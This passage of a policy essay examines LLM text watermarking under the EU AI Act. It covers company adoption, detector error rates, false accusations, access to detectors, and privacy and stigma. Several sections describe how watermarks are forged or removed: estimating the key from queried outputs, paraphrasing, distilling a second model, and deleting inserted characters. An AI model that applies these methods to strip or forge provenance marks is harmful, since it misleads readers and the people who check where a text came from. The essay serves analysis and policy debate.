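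Their attacker could use the watermarked model like any customer but had neither the key nor access to the detector. The attacker collected 30,000 responses, for $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and compared them with unmarked text to estimate which tokens the key favoured. A second model used these estimates to write new texts. More than 80% of the forgeries were of good quality and passed as watermarked on a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary text in a thousand. The success rate was about as high for harmful texts that the original model would have refused to write. When the attacker paraphrased existing unmarked texts to add the mark, at least 74% of attempts succeeded.

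The same knowledge makes removal easier. Against the robust variant, it raised the success rate of paraphrasing on long texts from almost zero to more than 80%, so length no longer protected the mark. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) presents a more adaptive version of the attack. In eight of its removal tests, the detector caught at most 3% of the altered texts, compared with at least 97% of the unaltered ones.

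Jovanović and colleagues attacked favoured-list designs. The variant that paraphrasing removed most easily was also the hardest to forge, but forgeries of it still succeeded 54% to 77% of the time. Giving the model several keys did not stop the attack. These experiments do not show how easily someone could forge the mark in Gemini or Claude.

*DITTO* (2025) proposes another way to forge a watermark, by training a second model on a watermarked model's output. Puccetti explains that the second model picks up the watermark along with the writing. This could happen without any intent to deceive. If a start-up trained its model on Claude's answers, some of the new model's text might test positive as Claude's.

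### The conflict between robustness and reliability

The easiest forgery needs no queries or training. Suppose a chatbot writes a 300-word leaflet stating that a medicine is unsafe in pregnancy, and someone changes "unsafe" to "safe". The watermark score barely moves, so the detector still correctly finds that the provider's model wrote nearly all of the text, and readers conclude that the model gave dangerous advice.

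In a study for the Commission, Puccetti identifies a basic conflict between two of the AI Act's requirements, robustness and reliability. A robust mark survives editing, so it can remain on a text after someone has changed the meaning. A digital signature in a file's metadata is reliable in the sense that nobody can forge it without the private key, and changing a single letter of the text invalidates it. But text copied out of the file no longer carries the signature.

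The EU Code asks for both a signature and a watermark where a file can hold them, but using both does not remove the conflict. As Puccetti notes, someone can strip the signature, alter the text and leave the watermark in place. The safest conclusion from a positive result is therefore that the provider's model produced much of the wording, but not necessarily the claim the reader sees.

Bileve, a proposed defence, puts two signals into a text's wording, a fine-grained signature that breaks when someone edits the text and a coarser pattern that survives. A detector could then show that the text came from a certain model but that someone has since changed it. Puccetti lists Bileve among promising ideas but finds that no single method yet overcomes all the weaknesses of watermarks.

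A watermark that anyone could check without being able to forge it would also end the dispute over who may use detectors. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that such a watermark can exist if certain components do. One is a summary of the text that stays the same under permitted edits. The text must also have room for the summary and a digital signature. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, so a 200-token reply would need to hold more than two and a half bits per token for the signature alone. That is more than most prose allows, since a choice between two equally likely words can hold only one bit. Puccetti adds that existing publicly checkable watermarks are less robust than those with secret keys.

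### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Mistral and DeepSeek publish such models. The usual watermarks come from the software that picks each token, not from the model itself. People who run an open-weight model choose that software, so they can leave the watermark out. They can also use an unmarked model to paraphrase text from a marked one.

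Developers can instead build the mark into the weights, which Puccetti calls structural marking. One method is to include watermarked text in the training data so the model learns to write with the pattern. In one experiment, marking 5% of the data was enough for statistically significant detection, and another team needed only 1%. Another method, GaussMark, adds small random numbers to some of the weights, and a detector given those numbers can test the text for their effect.

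Changing the generation software does not remove a built-in mark, but retraining the model can. Puccetti notes that retraining takes powerful hardware that an ordinary user may not have. However, one person with the hardware could publish a copy without the mark for everyone else. Companies also routinely retrain open models and could erase the mark by accident. Built-in marks are also weaker, so the detector needs a longer text, and in several designs it needs the model itself. Puccetti still considers them the best option for open-weight models and argues against restricting access to the models to solve the problem.

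The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not from Article 50. The article's marking duty applies to providers of AI systems. Weights alone are not a complete system, so a developer that publishes only weights may not be covered, while a company that builds a chatbot on them is. Someone who runs the model at home is, in practice, beyond the law's reach. Meta and Mistral, which have both released open-weight models, signed the EU Code, but they cannot control what other people do with the downloaded files.

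Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies running the same DeepSeek model, each with its own watermarking key. Even if every company obeyed the law, someone who found a suspicious post would have to query a hundred detectors. Hof could not establish how many such hosts exist but thinks there are probably hundreds.

Using many detectors also multiplies the false positives. At a threshold of z = 4, a single detector wrongly flags about one human text in 30,000, but a hundred detectors together would flag about one in 300. At the 1% false-positive rate common in research, about 63% of human texts would trigger at least one of the hundred. A stricter threshold solves this but requires longer passages. If each detector may flag only one human text in a million, a passage with 65% favoured tokens has to be about 250 tokens long to be detected,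 instead of 180.

Puccetti proposes a central service, run by a trusted authority, that would send each text to the participating providers and report their answers. The providers would keep their keys, which answers Goedecke's worry that making detectors work together would require companies to reveal how their marks work. But Hof points out that a leaked key lets people both remove the mark and forge it, so if a host's key leaked, both positive and negative results from that host would be weak evidence. Participation would be voluntary, so a text in which no detector found a mark might still come from a host that had not joined.

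## What a mandate does to companies, writers and readers

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a text watermark for ChatGPT but had not released it. According to the Journal's account, quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), OpenAI's staff had argued about the project for roughly two years, it had been ready for about a year, and one insider said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". The system was reportedly 99.9% effective, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the texts were or how many human texts the detector wrongly flagged.

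### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI had reason to fear losing customers. YPulse's *OpenAI’s latest tool can detect the use of artificial intelligence in papers* (2024) reports that in OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it introduced watermarks, and almost 70% worried about false accusations. The Journal's version adds the condition that a rival did not have watermarks.

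After the Journal's story, OpenAI updated an older post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), to explain why it was waiting. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* quotes the update. The watermark survived local changes, but people could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every word and then deleting the characters. The last method works on watermarks that depend on the preceding tokens, because deleting the characters removes some of the context the detector uses to reconstruct the pattern. OpenAI also feared that a watermark would stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers.

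Both worries were reasonable, and both remained when OpenAI began watermarking text in 2026. The main change had been in the law.

Scott Aaronson, who designed a watermark while working at OpenAI, argued for using one in a November 2022 lecture. He said it would make it harder for students to hand in a model's essays, for propagandists to fill comment sections with machine-written posts, and for people to imitate someone's style to incriminate them. He accepted that paraphrasing with another AI would defeat the watermark, but argued that passing off AI text as human should take more effort than copying and pasting.

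If only one company watermarks its text, it bears the cost and delivers little of the benefit, since students can switch to an unmarked chatbot. If every large provider must watermark, none of them loses customers to another for doing so. Companies could agree to watermark without a law, but each would gain by leaving the agreement.

### What companies did once the law applied

Google was watermarking Gemini's text by 2024, a clear counterexample to the claim that companies will only watermark text if a law requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI fit the claim better, since both give compliance with the AI Act as their reason for watermarking text.

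Anthropic went further than the law required and marked Claude's text worldwide. The United Nations University describes this as a "Brussels Effect", in which a company follows one market's rule everywhere because a single version of the product is cheaper. But Anthropic says it did this because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region, and that it will keep evaluating other approaches. The policy may therefore be temporary.

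By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before the law took effect. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

OpenAI, by contrast, planned to watermark text by default only for users in the EU. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes the plan, which the company announced on 5 October. Over the following weeks, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would start adding a watermark called textGrain to eligible text for these users. Businesses anywhere that build on OpenAI's models could turn it on for some models, but it would be off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies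 with significant limitations.

OpenAI's test results support that description. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words, and detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were edited. These results are a better guide to how well a detector can work on an ordinary chatbot answer than the 99.9% reported in 2024, though the two are not directly comparable.

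Anthropic was penalized for adopting a watermark first, although it is unclear how heavily. Some Claude users cancelled their subscriptions over the watermark, according to a news report linked in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). A free tool for stripping the mark appeared within 24 hours, according to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?*. Part of the anger was about how Anthropic announced the watermark. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, complained that the first announcement promised no change in quality without describing the method.

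Gemini's popularity suggests that a watermark need not drive many people away. In MIDiA's survey for the second quarter of 2026, about 40% of consumers used Gemini, compared with 50% who used ChatGPT and roughly 10% who used Claude. However, many Gemini users may not have known about its watermark, and publicity could change their behaviour.

The EU's law has removed the first-mover penalty only within the EU. An American who dislikes Claude's watermark can still switch to ChatGPT, which does not mark text by default outside the EU. If customers leave over this, Anthropic will have a commercial reason to find a way to limit its watermark to Europe.

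### False accusations

Teachers and editors already use style-based detectors, which guess from the writing alone. Early ones were inaccurate and unfair. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated but classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. Many of the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average fell to about 12%, so students could use AI to avoid being flagged.

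The best commercial AI-text detectors have improved greatly. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of several genres and lengths. One of the commercial detectors, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero. Older error rates are therefore weak evidence against today's best detectors, but schools don't always use the best, and a low average error rate can hide a high rate for one group of writers.

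A better detector also does not ensure that a school treats its result as only one piece of evidence. Australia's ABC News reported in 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating, and in March 2025 it stopped using Turnitin's detector. In early 2026 a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of Orion Newby, a student whose history essay Turnitin's software had flagged.

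A watermark detector's false positives are almost entirely due to chance, because the detector checks word choices against a secret key that has nothing to do with anyone's style. A second-language writer and a novelist therefore face about the same odds of being wrongly flagged, and the provider can calculate those odds in advance. A style-based detector, by contrast, repeatedly casts suspicion on anyone who happens to write like an AI model. Anthropic mentions models' frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y" as clues that such detectors might pick up.

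If a school checks a million human-written essays and flags any with a z-score of at least 4.2, the level that 130 favoured tokens out of 200 would reach, it will wrongly flag about 11 of them. If it lowers the threshold to 1.9 to catch shorter or more heavily edited AI text, it will wrongly flag about 29,000 with the same watermark.

OpenAI's published tests used a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 false flags per million human essays. Suppose students also hand in 100,000 unedited ChatGPT essays of 400 tokens, and the detector catches 95% of them. It then flags 95,000 essays correctly and 10,000 wrongly, so about one accusation in ten is false. If students hand in only 10,000 ChatGPT essays, the correct flags fall to 9,500 and just over half of the accusations are false. A school would need a much stricter threshold than OpenAI's, and would catch fewer cheats.

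The calculation assumes that chance alone produces the matches. But a human essay can test positive because it quotes a long watermarked chatbot answer, and a phrase the writer often uses may happen to match the key in essay after essay. Even so, a school that requires a high score can protect honest students far better with a watermark than with a detector whose error rate it cannot check.

### When a correct result misleads

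Many writers' main objection to watermarks is that they don't distinguish between using AI to write and using it to translate, a problem that error rates don't measure. Suppose one student asks Claude to write an essay, and another writes an essay in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it. Both essays carry a full watermark, and a test of the detector would count both as correct detections, though only the first student let a machine do the thinking. People writing in a second language have more reason to use AI for translation and rewording, so the watermark can burden them even when the detector makes no errors.

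Press accounts have stretched this point to cover proofreading. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, describes a mark on any text the model has touched, even if it only fixed the grammar, which the Act exempts. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* likewise warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up a human draft could leave an AI signature on it. Anthropic explains more precisely that a proofread text may contain too few corrections for a detector to find the mark. It does warn on its support page that proofread text can carry a mark, and the risk grows with the length of the document and the amount of rewriting, which may go well beyond grammar when a user asks Claude to "polish" a paragraph.

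Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, argues that a watermark shows only whether someone used AI, not how they used it. He has little sympathy for cheats, but he worries that readers hostile to any use of AI will accuse people who use it sensibly, as he does when reviewing and editing his own articles.

Bergmann (2026) writes in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* that the strength of the mark can indicate how much of a text Claude produced. That is partly right, but the score for strength also depends on the text's length. A 2,000-token report in which AI chose only a third of the words can score as high as a 200-token answer in which it chose them all. Dividing the score by length would help, but the subject would still matter, because AI-written mathematics carries a weaker mark than AI-written prose.

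How much this matters depends on the rule the school or publisher wants to enforce. A magazine that bans all AI-written sentences can act on a strong positive result. A university that permits translation but not ghostwriting needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the student.

### Who can check a text

In December 2026, ordinary readers still have no public tool for checking text from the three leading providers. Anthropic offers its detector in private preview to organisations such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some business customers can also use it to check their own Claude output. By including educational organisations, Anthropic goes beyond the experts named in the EU's code of practice, but a university has to apply for access, and a student accused of cheating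 cannot run the test on their own.

OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds OpenAI's watermark. The company has kept it off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, and considers applications for access from researchers and expert organisations case by case. Google opened its SynthID Detector to a waiting list of journalists, researchers and media professionals in May 2025, and the Substack writer mvidmar says it was still in early access in May 2026.

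The public has more access to detection tools for other kinds of content. Anyone can check images and audio with the tool described in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). But Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined thirteen companies' image and video detection tools in August 2026 and concluded that they needed work.

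Aaronson told the news site EUobserver that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*). A public detector would address his disappointment but add to Masnick's fear. It would let a reader check a suspicious article, but it would also let a hostile reader test everything a particular author has published, and it would help people who want to evade detection.

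Keeping watermark detectors closed doesn't stop the accusations, however. Readers can already use style-based tools, and Axios reports that the newsletter platform Substack has built one of them, Pangram, into its service. While providers keep their detectors closed, the public judges authors with these tools, whose errors are harder to predict than a watermark detector's.

Social media platforms could check posts for their users, but the volume would be a problem. The Decoder (2024) reports OpenAI's statement that its watermark rarely flagged human text by mistake, but would still produce many false positives across large volumes of text. If the false positive rate were 1%, a platform that checked ten million human-written posts would wrongly flag 100,000.

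Readers can also misunderstand what it means when a test finds no watermark. Erz, a scholar who studies text with statistics, writes in *On AI Text Watermarking* (2026) that a text with no discernible pattern was probably written by a human, though he admits to simplifying. Anthropic warns against that conclusion. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, similarly criticises such marks for covering both too much and too little.

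### Anonymity, compelled speech and stigma

Digital rights groups disagree more about what a mark might reveal than about whether AI content should be identifiable. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, generally supports transparency rules and took part in the process behind the EU's code, but it also warns of surveillance. Techdirt recounts an example from the group's report in which a documentary maker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software asked for her name, email and country when she installed it, and it supports provenance metadata, which might identify her.

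That danger comes from metadata, not from the watermarks now used in text. Anthropic states that its mark contains nothing about the user, organisation or conversation. This promise matters because a provider could instead give each customer a separate key and trace a leaked memo to the account that produced it. A mandate that protected anonymous writers would forbid this. It would also avoid pushing providers to store everything their models write, which is a greater risk to privacy than a mark shared by all users.

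Access Now, an international digital rights group, took a conditional position in a 2023 paper on when and how watermarking can help uphold human rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group, is more sceptical. In *AI Watermarking Won't Curb Disinformation* (2024), Jacob Hoffman-Andrews argued that people who want to deceive will remove the marks or use tools that never add them. This argument is stronger against a mandate aimed at propaganda than against one aimed at careless copying.

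In 2019 the EFF also objected on free-speech grounds to a US bill that would have required watermarks and disclosures on deepfakes. The US Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because requiring a label on parodies compelled speech.

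These precedents apply more directly to visible labels, which make a speaker tell the audience something, than to watermarks, which are hidden from readers and don't name the author. A court might still object to a law that changes how a company's software chooses words, and Erz notes that some critics regard any use of AI as expression that the law should not regulate. American courts have not yet settled whether a text watermark mandate would be constitutional.

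The evidence for stigma is stronger. In the 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for their work. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the person admitted it. A hidden mark that outsiders can test for makes exposure more likely, so Masnick's concern for second-language writers and disabled people has some experimental support. The concern applies equally when a style-based detector exposes the AI use. Writers who can disclose translation or editing in advance have some protection.

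Masnick also argues that the EU legislated against a deepfake threat that never really materialised. This is a weaker argument against marking text, because text can be faked on a large scale without deepfakes, as it was in the millions of fake comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission in 2017.

### What people want, and what pollsters asked

Polls show broad support for knowing what AI made, but their questions rarely distinguish visible labels from hidden watermarks. In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported "the idea of an AI detection tool" by four to one, according to the Journal's report, quoted by Willison (2024). Support for a tool that anyone could use may not extend to a watermark that only approved organisations can check.

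The Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans how important it is to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by AI or by people. 76% said it was extremely or very important, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell. Because the question covered all three together, the results do not show how many people would want a rule for text alone. The question also did not specify a method, and a visible label would help people tell more directly than a watermark they cannot see.

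In a 2024 survey of news audiences by Trusting News, a project that advises journalists, 94% of respondents wanted newsrooms to disclose their use of AI. The question was about notices to readers rather than watermarks. Respondents had chosen to answer surveys from their own news outlets, so the figure probably overstates support among the general public.

Of these surveys, only OpenAI's poll of its own users covered watermarks. In it, 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. They do not necessarily oppose a mandate, since a law that binds every provider would remove the option of switching to a rival without watermarks.
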